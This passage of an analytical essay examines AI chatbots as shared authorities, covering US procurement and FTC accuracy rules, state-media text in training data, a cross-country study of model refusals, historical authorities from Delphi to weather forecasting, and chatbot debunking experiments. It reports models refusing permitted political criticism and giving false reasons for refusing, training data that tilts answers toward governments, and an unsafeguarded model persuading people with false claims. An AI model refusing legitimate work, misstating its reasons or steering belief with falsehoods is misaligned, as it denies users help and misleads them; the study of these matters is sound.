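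The General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of other agencies, drafted a tougher contract clause. It would let the government test models against its own benchmarks, cancel the contract of a vendor that failed, and make that vendor pay for removing the system. EPIC, a privacy group, and its coalition partners objected that the draft doesn't define its main terms, so any administration could use it to push developers toward its own politics.

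That objection seems fair, because a vendor that doesn't know what the examiner wants will probably guess from the president's speeches. Whether the public would notice depends on how companies comply. A company could give its government customers a separate system prompt and leave the chatbot unchanged for everyone else. If it retrained the underlying model as a precaution, the change would affect a member of the public asking about a vaccine as well as a clerk at the Energy Department.

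### Distortion as consumer fraud

The government's hesitation about the private market lasted less than five months. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain how federal law applies to states that make companies alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed answer, the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which the FTC published on 7 July.

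Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the legal theory. AI companies have led customers to expect that their systems will try to answer accurately, so secretly steering answers toward some other goal may count as deception under the FTC Act. Honest mistakes caused by the limits of the technology don't count as deception. A company can protect itself by telling users what goals it has set for its model, but a line buried in the terms of service may not be enough.

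Suppose a company wanted more people to be vaccinated and trained its chatbot to leave out a vaccine's rare side effect. The sixty-year-old woman would have been misled for her own good. The FTC's proposal would cover this case, and many people who dislike the proposal would still want somebody to stop the company. The commission's examples involve different politics, such as a developer that trains a model to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices" in the facts. Almost all of the examples are hypothetical, as Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive?* (2026) notes, and the one real case was about a company that exaggerated its chatbot's ability to replace people.

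Colorado is the FTC's main target among the states. Its law exposes AI companies to liability for discriminatory results, and the FTC (2026) thinks it "appears to coerce" them into altering their models to suit the state's ideology. On the FTC's theory, a company that alters its models this way without telling customers may be deceiving them, and obeying state law is no defence. The National Consumer Law Center, in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, answers that the commission wrongly treats every attempt to reduce bias as a loss of accuracy. A hiring model that underrates women's résumés is already inaccurate, and correcting it should make it better at finding good workers.

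The most thorough criticism comes from three digital-rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026). They argue that a language model has no unaltered state that an honest company could restore. A freshly pretrained model is barely usable, and turning it into an assistant means choosing which answers are better. It is possible to check a single fact, or the error rate of a program that reads medical scans, but accuracy is not a meaningful measure of a chatbot's overall behaviour or a search engine's ranking. They also ask readers to imagine an agency ordering newspapers to drop their undisclosed ideology or print a disclaimer. They believe that the First Amendment forbids both, and that a later commission could use the same power against a model's answers on climate science or vaccine safety.

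They concede that the procurement order may well be lawful, since the government can choose what it buys. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sides with the FTC against Colorado's law on free-speech grounds but wants the commission to restrain itself too.

An agency could identify a secret instruction even though the groups are right that nobody can define a neutral model. For example, Grok's prompt had a line that protected Elon Musk and Donald Trump, and an agency could have called it deceptive without deciding what a perfectly balanced chatbot would say. It is hard to imagine this commission bringing that case, though, and a company worried about an investigation has to consider who would be investigating. The Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August 2026, and the commission doesn't appear to have adopted a final version since. The proposal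 may influence companies anyway, because cautious legal departments often act before a policy is final.

### Influence through the text that models learn from

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, published in *Nature* in May 2026 by Waight, Yang and colleagues, examined a less obvious kind of influence. It traced Chinese state-scripted news from the web into models' training data and then into their answers.

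UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* examines CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared many five-word sequences with news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. That is about 41 times the figure for documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached almost a quarter in some cases. Only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would have kept most of the material. Commercial models had evidently been trained on such material too. When given the first half of a distinctive state-media phrase, they completed it 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed ordinary web phrases.

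To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers trained a small open model, Llama-2-13b, on additional documents. After as few as 6,400 state-media documents, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Other Chinese media had less effect, and general Chinese web text had less still. This experiment matters most to the argument because it separates the effect of the state's scripts from that of other features of Chinese writing. But the additional training was concentrated on these documents, whereas a commercial model's training data includes them among trillions of words and is followed by feedback training. The experiment therefore shows that state-media text can change a model's answers, but not how much it changes ChatGPT's.

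The researchers tested commercial models by asking them the same questions about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and in English. Nine people then judged the pairs of answers without knowing which was which. They found the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China in 75.3% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. On questions that weren't about China, the language made no difference. The researchers also looked at 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. Where the press was less free, the models' answers were more favourable to the government in the local language than in English, though this result is only a correlation.

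The models in the paper date from 2023 and 2024. Messing, a co-author, repeated the main tests on current models, and every one was still more favourable to China's government in Chinese. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. DeepSeek V4 Pro stood out by praising China heavily in English as well, using phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy". This suggests a way to distinguish text a model merely absorbed from deliberate training. The influence of absorbed text should appear mostly in the language it was written in, while the influence of deliberate training is more likely to appear in all languages.

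Margaret Roberts, another co-author, cautions that the study isn't evidence that AI companies wanted to please any government, or that governments had chatbots in mind when they controlled the press. Governments may now start to consider chatbots when they do so. The effect depends on the language of the question, so a Chinese speaker in Vancouver who asks in Chinese also gets the more flattering account.

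Chatbots did well in one test, however. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked chatbots and search engines questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than the search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse, and more Americans read these summaries than use chatbots.

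Both findings can be true, because a chatbot can check a false story against other reports, but a favorable description of a ruling party contains no specific claim to check. The test is also weak evidence about the influence of a developer's own government, since Iran and Russia can't cancel a contract with Google or investigate OpenAI.

### Refusals that cross borders

The Oversight Board's questions to DeepSeek were part of a larger study of ten models from six companies. The Board chose five places that enforce laws punishing criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In each place it named four targets: an office such as the presidency, the person holding it or another leader, an institution, and the government as a whole.

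The Board sent each model seven requests about every target. Two were for criticism, one as a protest flyer and one as a satirical limerick. Three were for the yes-or-no opinions described earlier. The last two were for an argument that violence against the target was justified and a limerick depicting or endorsing violence. The Board repeated each request five times and collected 13,524 answers. It sent the requests in English from Australia and used a classifier to sort the answers into refusals and compliance. The classifier agreed with human reviewers 97% of the time.

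On the flyers and limericks, the models refused 14% of requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive group. That estimate is rough because it covers only ten places, and its confidence interval runs from about 3 to 27. The models also differed widely, as these eight show.

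| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The other requests produced no such gap. Models refused 41% of the opinion questions for both groups, and more than 90% of the requests involving violence. When they gave an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments, but also more likely to advise against protesting the restrictive ones. The reason seems to be the danger of protesting more than approval of the government, since 57% of the answers advising against protest in restrictive places mentioned risk, compared with 12% in permissive places.

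The models' explanations for refusing were often wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write a flyer against Turkey's president, saying it never targets political figures "regardless of country", but it wrote flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles every time. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king to a user who was not in Thailand.

The Board says it could not determine the cause. Models may have learned from their training text that some rulers are dangerous to mock. Safety training may have made them cautious, or companies may have set limits deliberately, perhaps after pressure from a government. The Board worries that protesters in Brisbane could find an AI unwilling to help them criticise Saudi Arabia. Its flyer request is a poor test of that worry because it described a protest in Saudi Arabia, so a model could reasonably infer that the user was there and might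 go to prison for the flyer. The limerick request mentions no protest, which makes it a better test of censorship, and the models refused it less often.

Taiwan's refusal rate is also hard to explain by its laws, which strongly protect free speech. It was the fifth-highest of the ten, mostly because of Anthropic's models, which perhaps treat anything related to the dispute with Beijing as sensitive.

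### Whether many providers protect against state pressure

Having several providers helps when a model refuses outright, because the user knows to try another. Someone whom Claude turned away in March could have got the flyer from Grok in a minute. Ownership doesn't explain the difference between models, because Google's two models behaved in opposite ways. Commercial exposure doesn't explain much either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every flyer against Xi Jinping even though Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and Grok wrote every flyer against Saudi rulers even though Saudi investors had put money into xAI.

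Having several companies in a market is a much weaker safeguard when its government makes a deliberate demand. Suppose each of five companies has a 70% chance of giving in (an invented figure). If they decided independently, all five would give in only about 17% of the time, and the rest of the time customers could switch to a company that had refused. But if they all depend on the same government contracts and fear the same regulator, they will tend to decide the same way, and the chance that all five give in moves toward 70%. Companies in China have even less room to refuse, because one that fails the exam can't lawfully offer its chatbot to the public.

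Adding providers does not reduce the influence that comes through training text, because the providers collect the same web pages. Messing found the language gap in every current model he tested, regardless of which company made it.

Providers that answer to different governments are a better safeguard. A reader who asks an American and a Chinese model the same question about Taiwan, in both English and Chinese, has a fair chance of noticing where the answers differ, though few people will do this. Open-weight models also help, as R1 1776 shows, but only if someone has the skill and motive to retrain them.

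The Board's proposed remedies would make state pressure easier to see. It wants AI companies to publish the government requests they receive, as Google already does for its search engine, and to tell users when a law or a government request has affected an answer. It also points to social media companies' practice of sometimes hiding a post only in the country whose law forbids it. If AI companies did the same, Thailand's law would not affect answers in other countries, but people in Thailand would still get the censored advisor.

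## How earlier central authorities failed or lasted

People relied on central authorities long before chatbots existed, and the results varied widely. This section compares six cases: the oracle at Delphi, the Catholic Index of Forbidden Books, Trofim Lysenko's control of Soviet biology, the credit-rating agencies before 2008, American network television news, and weather forecasting. The comparison covers who paid for the answers, who could check them, whether people could turn to rivals, how quickly errors became apparent, and how people corrected them.

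### The oracle at Delphi

For more than a thousand years, until the fourth century AD, Greeks and foreigners took questions to a priestess at Delphi, in central Greece, who answered on behalf of the god Apollo. In Chalke Festival's *Delphi*, a chapter from his book on the site, the historian Michael Scott reconstructs the procedure from sources of very different dates, because no ancient writer left a full account.

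The Pythia, the priestess at Delphi, gave full consultations on only nine days a year. Under an agreement of 402 BC, the city of Phaselis paid 7 drachmas and 2 obols for an official question, while one of its citizens paid 4 obols for a private one, about two days' pay for an Athenian juror. Delphians went first, followed by Greeks whose cities or tribes sat on the sanctuary's governing council, then other Greeks, then foreigners. A favoured city could go first within its group, a privilege Chios received after giving the sanctuary a huge altar.

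Most visitors to the oracle at Delphi asked which of two actions would be better, or which god to pray to first. They rarely asked what would happen. A city that took the advice and met disaster could never find out how the other choice would have gone. King Croesus of Lydia did ask whether he would win a war against Persia, and the Pythia, the oracle's priestess, told him that he would destroy a great empire. He attacked and lost his own empire, but he could not show that she had been wrong because she had not said which empire would fall.

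Cities often went to Delphi because their citizens could not agree. Sending envoys and waiting for a consultation day gave everyone more time to think, and an ambiguous answer led the citizens to debate the question again, now with a god's authority behind one or two of the options. Scott therefore calls the oracle a "sense-making mechanism" rather than a fortune-telling service. Other scholars attribute Delphi's success to its priests, who heard news from visitors from all over the Mediterranean and could make well-informed guesses. Scott thinks this helps explain Delphi's later success but not its rise, because at first no more news reached Delphi than anywhere else.

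Historians disagree about how much oracles changed what Greek cities did. Powell (2009), in *Divination, Royalty and Insecurity in Classical Sparta*, contrasts Joseph Fontenrose, who concluded that the genuine responses had no "direct and active influence" on the Greek states, with W. K. Pritchett, who thought the influence was immense. Powell is suspicious of the qualifiers in Fontenrose's conclusion, and asks how much the words "genuine", "direct" and "active" exclude.

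Ancient reports of bribery suggest that contemporaries thought the oracle at Delphi worth corrupting. In the *Histories* (trans. A. D. Godley, 1920), Herodotus repeats an Athenian story that a group of exiles bribed the Pythia to tell every Spartan visitor to free Athens from its tyrants. The Spartans sent an army, although the tyrants were their friends. Herodotus also says that the Spartan king Cleomenes had an influential Delphian, Cobon, persuade the priestess Periallus to declare that his fellow king Demaratus was not his supposed father's son. In *History of the Peloponnesian War*, Thucydides records an accusation that another Spartan king bribed the oracle to get himself recalled from exile.

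Some of these stories may be slander. But as Powell comments on a similar tale about the Spartan general Lysander, even an invented plot shows that Spartans expected an oracle's word to persuade people. When the Cleomenes affair came to light, the Delphians exiled Cobon and removed Periallus, but Demaratus had already lost his throne.

Delphi never had a monopoly. People could consult the rustling oak at Dodona, throw dice or hire a seer in the street, and the Athenian tyrant Peisistratus never used Delphi. Scott regards the bribery as an aberration that did not shake belief in the system. But the system's durability is poor evidence of its accuracy, since hardly any of its answers could be proved wrong.

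### The Index of Forbidden Books

Pope Paul IV issued the first Roman Index in 1559, about fifteen years after the University of Paris began publishing its own list. The Roman Index condemned roughly 1,000 writings. According to *Freedom of the Press?* (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, 2021), more than half contained nothing against religion and were listed only because their authors had left the Catholic faith. Printers and booksellers objected, and in 1564 a papal commission replaced the Index with a new list and general rules about what to ban.

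Rome considered the Index of Forbidden Books binding on all Catholics but depended on local rulers to enforce it. Portugal, Bavaria and what is now Belgium adopted the 1564 rules by royal edict. France and most of Germany did not, and the Spanish Inquisition published its own lists. In Venice, officials inspected bookshops and the customs house, fined booksellers and burned what they found. Paris printers lost business to Lyon, Montpellier and other towns where nobody could enforce the theologians' bans.

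Copernicus's book on the motion of the Earth gives a rough measure of the Index's reach. Its observations might help with the calendar, so the Church did not ban it outright. In 1620 the Church ordered changes to ten passages to present the Earth's motion as a hypothesis. The astronomer Owen Gingerich later checked surviving copies and, according to SpaceNews, found the corrections in about 60% of those that were in Italy at the time and in virtually none of those elsewhere.

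Historians and economists still argue about what the Index achieved. According to *The Index of Prohibited Books*, a Catholic Herald review of Robin Vose's history, Vose stresses that the censors' task became impossible once presses produced new works faster than anyone could read them. Becker and colleagues found a larger effect than this might suggest. They compared authors on each list with authors who were not on it, before and after the ban, in cities within 500 kilometres. After the Paris list of 1544, printing of the forbidden authors fell by more than two thirds relative to the others.

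They also found that cities printing more forbidden authors attracted more eminent people and grew faster. This is weaker evidence about censorship, since a city willing to print Luther probably differed from its neighbours in other ways.

Blasutto and de la Croix (2023), in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, studied scholars in Italian universities and academies. Counting later editions, the median published scholar active between 1470 and 1539 has 93 publications in today's library catalogues, compared with 27 for 1680 to 1749. Across Europe as a whole, the median barely changed, from 53 to 51. To separate censorship from other causes, they built a model in which printers choose between safe and unorthodox books, and each generation of authors learns from the books that survive. In the model, censoring 18% of unorthodox books cut the share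 of unorthodox authors from 52% to 29%.

They estimate that the average log of publications per scholar, a measure that keeps a few prolific authors from dominating, would have been 43% higher without censorship. Italy's falling incomes had about a quarter of that effect. Roughly half the loss came from talented people moving into safer subjects, which a list of banned books would not show. The exact figure depends on the model, but the mechanism is plausible.

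So Vose and the economists can both be right. The Index could not stop Protestant ideas from spreading across Europe, but it could still do serious damage where officials enforced it. It was also extremely slow to correct its mistakes. It dropped Copernicus only in the 1835 edition, long after astronomers outside the censors' reach had accepted that the Earth moves. The Vatican gave up the Index in 1966.

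### Lysenko and Soviet biology

Scholars under the Index could still print their work abroad, but Soviet geneticists had no such option after 1948. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist, made his name in the late 1920s with vernalization, chilling the seeds of winter crops so that farmers could sow them in spring. He claimed that it would greatly increase harvests and that the plants would pass the change on to their offspring, though geneticists already knew the second claim was false. Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky (2019), in *Lysenkoism Against Genetics*, report that leading plant scientists called the technique promising but asked for thorough tests. In 1931 the government ordered farms to use it immediately.

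Soviet agriculture was in crisis after Stalin forced peasants into collective farms, and Lysenko promised new crop varieties in two or three years when geneticists were promising them in four or five. By 1935 it was clear that vernalization took an impractical amount of work and could even reduce harvests, because fewer of the treated seeds sprouted. Lysenko blamed the failure on enemies, which suited Stalin.

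The authorities then began to imprison and shoot Lysenko's critics. Between 1936 and 1938 they shot 12 of the 52 members of the Soviet agricultural academy, and Lysenko became its president in 1938. He and his ideologist denounced Nikolai Vavilov, a geneticist who had assembled a unique seed collection from around 50 countries, to the head of the government. Vavilov went to prison in 1940 and died there of starvation in 1943. At least ten leading researchers at the institute he had run were also shot or died in prison.

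Even so, biologists kept criticising Lysenko, and schools and universities kept teaching genetics, until August 1948. Stalin reviewed the speech that Lysenko gave to the academy that month. Only eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics. Lysenko then announced that the party's Central Committee had approved his report, and three of the eight recanted at once. That autumn universities dismissed 127 teachers, including 66 professors. Several thousand people eventually lost their jobs or were demoted. Officials destroyed textbooks and laboratory strains.

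Historians disagree about whether this outcome was inevitable. Some think the geneticists had gained the upper hand by 1947 and that the party had no settled preference. In the spring of 1948 Yuri Zhdanov, who oversaw science for the party, criticised Lysenko in a lecture, and in August *Pravda* printed Zhdanov's apology. Borinskaya and colleagues think Lysenko was bound to win, because the Cold War put scientists with Western friends under suspicion and Stalin needed somebody to blame for another famine. Siegelbaum, in *Lysenkoism in Biology*, cautions that people often assume the episode was more typical of how Soviet science and ideology interacted than it was.

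Lysenko's mistakes showed quickly. He promised Stalin a wheat that would yield 15,000 kilograms per hectare when ordinary fields gave 700 or 800, and any farm could weigh its harvest. But the people who saw the failures could not safely report them. Some breeders protected themselves by using genetics while crediting Lysenko. *Human genetics in troubled times and places* describes a cleverer method that Hans Stubbe used in East Germany, where party officials were less convinced by Lysenko. Stubbe declared that Lysenko must be right and that the rest of the world only needed more proof, then repeated the experiments under careful controls. The results were consistently the opposite of what Lysenko claimed.

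Lysenko's protection weakened after Stalin died in 1953. Two years later more than 300 scientists, including leaders of the nuclear and space programmes whom the government could hardly dismiss, signed a letter demanding an end to his dominance. Lysenko lost the presidency of the academy, but Nikita Khrushchev kept him as an adviser, and it was still risky to criticise him. He lost that protection only when Khrushchev was removed from power in October 1964. A commission then inspected the records of his experimental farm and published a harshly critical report. His followers kept many of their posts, and the man who had chaired the 1948 meeting ran the academy until 1978.

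### The credit-rating agencies

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay. Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch issue most of the world's ratings. They originally sold ratings to investors, but in the early 1970s they began charging the companies whose bonds they rated. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission started using the ratings of officially recognised agencies to decide how much capital stockbrokers had to hold. Other regulators wrote ratings into their own rules, so many banks and funds needed their investments to have good ratings, whether or not they trusted those ratings.

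Before 2008, banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities and paid credit rating agencies to rate them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crash, reported in 2011 that Moody's income from rating such complex products grew from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006, when it made up 44% of the company's revenue. That year Moody's gave an AAA rating to 30 mortgage securities every working day, and it later downgraded 83% of them.

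Defaults were very common, as well as downgrades. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), the statistician Nate Silver compares the forecast and actual default rates of collateralized debt obligations, which banks often assembled from the riskier slices of other mortgage securities. Standard & Poor's had estimated that those rated AAA had a 0.12% chance of defaulting within five years. About 28% of them defaulted, more than 200 times the predicted rate.

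The agencies' models all gave too little weight to the possibility that borrowers everywhere would get into trouble together, because house prices had not fallen across the whole United States since the Depression. For example, suppose a security loses money only if at least four of its ten mortgages fail, and each has a 10% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the security loses money about 1.3% of the time. Now suppose there is a 10% chance of a housing crash, and that each mortgage has a 55% chance of failing in a crash and a 5% chance otherwise. Each mortgage still has a 10% chance of failing overall, but the security now loses money about 9% of the time.

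Economists still debate how much of the rating agencies' failure was honest error. John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang (2012) examined 916 collateralized debt obligations and found that a leading agency had often made the AAA portion larger than its own main model justified. The securities with the biggest adjustments were later downgraded most severely. This is consistent with the suspicion that the agencies were trying to please their customers, although analysts under pressure may also have believed their adjustments were right.

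Competition made matters worse, because a bank that disliked one agency's rating could take its business to another. Rising house prices also hid errors for years. Borrowers who could not keep up payments could refinance or sell, so bad loans looked like good ones. In 2010 Congress told federal regulators to remove their requirements to use ratings, and in 2015 Standard & Poor's paid $1.375 billion to settle claims by the federal government and several states. The three agencies still dominate the market, and the issuers of the debt they rate still pay them.

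### Three television networks

From the 1950s to the 1980s, most Americans who watched national television news chose between NBC, CBS and ABC. Matthews uses this period as his example of a technology that narrows people's picture of events. According to figures he quotes from Charles Ponce de Leon's history of television news, 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time in the mid-1960s were tuned to one of the three newscasts, and 75% were by the mid-1970s. These figures overstate the share of the population that was watching, because they count only sets that were switched on.

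Advertisers paid for the programmes, and with only three networks competing, none had much reason to stand out. All three relied heavily on politicians, diplomats and spokesmen for important organisations. Ponce de Leon argues that this gave viewers the illusion that everybody who mattered held views within a narrow range. Viewers could compare the networks with one another and with newspapers, and from 1949 to 1987 federal rules required stations to air contrasting views on controversial issues. But comparing the networks would not reveal what all three had left out.

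Civil rights coverage had obvious gaps. In 1961 William Paley, the head of CBS, fired the correspondent Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, activists who rode buses through the South to challenge segregation. A few years later, to Smith's annoyance, broadcasters could say the same things without trouble. An official commission on the urban riots of 1967 concluded that American news media reported from the standpoint of a white man's world. Nobody had to issue a correction, because each report could be accurate.

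Daniel Hallin's study of Vietnam coverage, *The Uncensored War* (1986), likewise found that television became more critical of the war mainly after politicians in Washington had begun to disagree about it. The best-known exception is Walter Cronkite's CBS broadcast in February 1968, in which he called the war a stalemate. Matthews thinks the broadcast mattered because it had a shared audience. The media historian W. Joseph Campbell considers its influence a myth, partly because polls in late 1967 already showed more Americans calling the war a mistake than defending it.

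The networks lost their position because cable gave viewers more choice from the 1980s on and many took it, not because the public caught them in a major error.

### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasting is at least as centralised as television news was. A handful of organisations run the largest global models. They depend on readings from satellites, balloons and ground stations, which governments share through the World Meteorological Organization, a United Nations agency. Taxpayers fund most of this. More than 30 states support the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which has issued forecasts since 1979. Private companies mostly build on the public data and models.

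Anyone can check a weather forecast the next day by going outdoors, and the forecasting centres continuously score their forecasts against the observed weather. Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet (2015) reported in *Nature* that forecasts three to ten days ahead had improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast was as accurate as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. Richard Alley and colleagues (2019) reported in *Science* that five-day forecasts had become as accurate as one-day forecasts were in 1980. The US weather agency says its five-day forecasts are right about 90% of the time, its seven-day forecasts about 80%, and forecasts for ten days or more only about half the time.

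Forecasters have still made serious mistakes. In October 1987 Britain's Met Office failed to warn the public how severe a storm would be, and the storm killed 18 people in Britain. After an official inquiry, the Met Office improved its observations and computer models. In 2012 the European Centre's model predicted about a week ahead that Hurricane Sandy would turn toward the American coast, while the main American model predicted for several more days that it would stay out at sea. The embarrassment helped persuade Congress to pay for better computers. National centres compete for prestige but exchange data every few hours, and forecasters can compare or average their results.

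Since 1992 the European and American centres have also run their models many times with slightly different starting conditions, which shows how uncertain a forecast is. Commercial pressure can distort even a forecast that everyone can check. Silver found that it rained about 20% of the time when the National Weather Service gave a 20% chance of rain, but only about 5% of the time when the Weather Channel, a commercial broadcaster, gave the same chance. Viewers resent unexpected rain more than an unexpectedly dry day, so the channel exaggerated small chances of rain.

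### What separates the lasting from the failed

| Authority | Who paid | Who could check | How fast errors showed | Rivals | How errors were corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Visitors | Hardly anyone | Almost never | Many oracles and seers | Delphians punished bribery; visitors reinterpreted answers |
| Index | Church and Catholic rulers | Scholars beyond its reach | Over decades | Printers in other places | Censors revised it, sometimes two centuries late |
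| Lysenko | Soviet state | Biologists, at great risk | Within a few harvests | Illegal after 1948 | Political leaders dropped him after 30 years |
| Rating agencies | Sellers of the securities | Few investors | After years, then all at once | A few firms with similar models | Crash, new law, settlements |
| Network news | Advertisers | Newspapers and viewers | Slowly, for omissions | Two similar networks | Opinion shifted; cable arrived |
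| Weather services | Mostly taxpayers | Everyone | Within days | Other national centres | Forecasters rescore and revise constantly |

Only the weather services have both lasted and become steadily more accurate. Quick feedback is part of the reason, but Lysenko's harvests provided that too. Unlike Soviet biologists, weather forecasters can point out a colleague's mistake without losing their jobs or their lives, and their institutions expect them to act on it.

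Public funding doesn't explain the difference either, since taxpayers supported both. Whether the funder wants a particular answer matters more. Stalin wanted to hear that harvests would soon soar, and banks wanted AAA ratings. A government that pays for a storm forecast usually just wants to know where the storm is going. Rivals help when they compete to be right, as the American and European weather centres do. They did little good when rating agencies competed for the approval of the banks they were judging, or when three networks interviewed the same officials.

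Delphi and the Index show that an authority can last for centuries without being accurate. Delphi avoided answers that events could refute and left the final decision to the people who asked. The Church could keep publishing its Index even if printers in Amsterdam ignored it. The rating agencies survived a major failure because investors and borrowers had no obvious replacement.

These patterns are suggestive, but six hand-picked cases cannot prove a rule. All six are famous, so the sample favours disasters and remarkable survivors over the many reference works and standards bodies that worked without attracting much notice. Even if each of the five questions had only two possible answers, there would be 32 combinations, and six cases cover at most six. Each authority also dealt with a fairly narrow range of questions, whereas people ask the same chatbot about tomorrow's rain, where a mistake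 shows within a day, and about their pensions, where a mistake may not show for thirty years.

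## Whether a shared AI can bring people to agree

Supporters of a shared AI authority hope that common advice can bring people to agree on questions they cannot settle by observation. But people who agree on the facts may still disagree about policy. Two neighbours may both come to believe that a vaccine has one rare side effect and still disagree about whether the state should require it. They may also believe in the side effect only because the same chatbot told them, in which case neither could explain to a doubter why it is true. Researchers have studied changes in factual belief far more than changes in policy views, and have only recently begun to separate persuasion by evidence from deference.

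### Arguing with conspiracy believers

The best-known experiments began with conspiracy beliefs. Many psychologists thought that facts could hardly change these beliefs because they satisfy a need, such as a wish for certainty or for feeling unique. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they were generic. Believers often know many details that a leaflet doesn't address.

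The researchers asked American adults online to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence that had persuaded them. GPT-4 Turbo condensed the theory into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The analysis excluded anyone who rated it below 50. Most of the rest then had a three-round conversation of about eight minutes with the model, which had received their evidence and been instructed to talk them out of the theory. A control group chatted with the model about firefighters, American medicine, or cats and dogs. Everyone then rated the sentence again.

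In the first experiment, with 774 people, belief in the theory discussed fell 16.8 points further among those who argued with the AI than in the control group. In a larger second experiment, the difference was 12.3 points. About 27% of those who argued with the AI in the first experiment ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Two months later, their belief had not detectably risen again. Even if everyone who skipped the follow-up had returned to their original view, the effect would still have been nearly 13 points. Belief in theories they had not discussed fell by only about 3 points, while in the control group it rose by 1.6.

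In 2026 *Science*, which had published the paper, warned readers about its data. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset, and that the screening rules described in the article didn't match those used in the analysis. The authors sent the journal a corrected analysis, which they say gives results of the same direction, significance and size, but *Science* was still evaluating it when it issued the notice. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* quotes the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who says he and his students have reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The basic finding therefore seems more reliable than the exact figures from 2024.

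### Evidence or deference

Participants might have changed their minds because the AI gave them good reasons, or because they believed it was a neutral authority. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to find out which by removing one element of the conversation at a time. Their first experiment used GPT-4 and their second used GPT-5.2.

| What participants got | Experiment | Fall in belief, in points |
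|---|---|---|
| Standard conversation | 1 | 10.9 |
| Warning that the AI would try to change their mind | 1 | 9.1 |
| Exchange presented as a debate | 1 | 11.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 1 | 11.6 |
| AI answers about half as long | 1 | 13.8 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 1 | 3.8 |
| Standard conversation | 2 | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, no conversation | 2 | 11.8 |
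| Conversation about something else | 2 | 1.4 |

Only removing the facts and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. In that version, the AI still told people that the theory was false but relied more on stories and appeals to empathy, and it had about a third of the effect of the full conversation. The other comparisons were less sensitive than the table suggests. Each could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half the main effect, so the AI's apparent neutrality may have helped somewhat without showing up in the results.

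Trust in AI mattered a little, but in this data pooled with the 2024 experiments, people with low trust still moved by almost 11 points. Boissin, Costello and colleagues found that the effect holds when people take the AI for a human (*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 2025). A separate team, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, concluded that chatbots reduce belief in health conspiracies even though people see them as AI (*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, 2026). An overlapping team, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, extended the method to much older beliefs (*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*).

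Arguing with an AI can also reduce belief in new conspiracy theories. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes experiments in the days after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the murder of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Belief in conspiracy theories about these events fell more among people who argued with an AI than among people who read a fact sheet or discussed something else. One to two months later, some analyses, though not all, showed lower belief in other conspiracy theories.

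These results are encouraging for anyone who thinks evidence matters, but participants had no realistic way to check the evidence they were given. The standard conversation contained about 26 factual claims, too many to look up in a few minutes. People may have weighed the arguments while taking the facts on trust. In Costello and colleagues' experiments on promoting conspiracy theories, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by a similar amount, 12.1 points, when it argued against one. More than a quarter of its claims in favor of the theories were plainly false. A second conversation that corrected those claims brought belief below its starting level, which is reassuring if somebody provides the correction.

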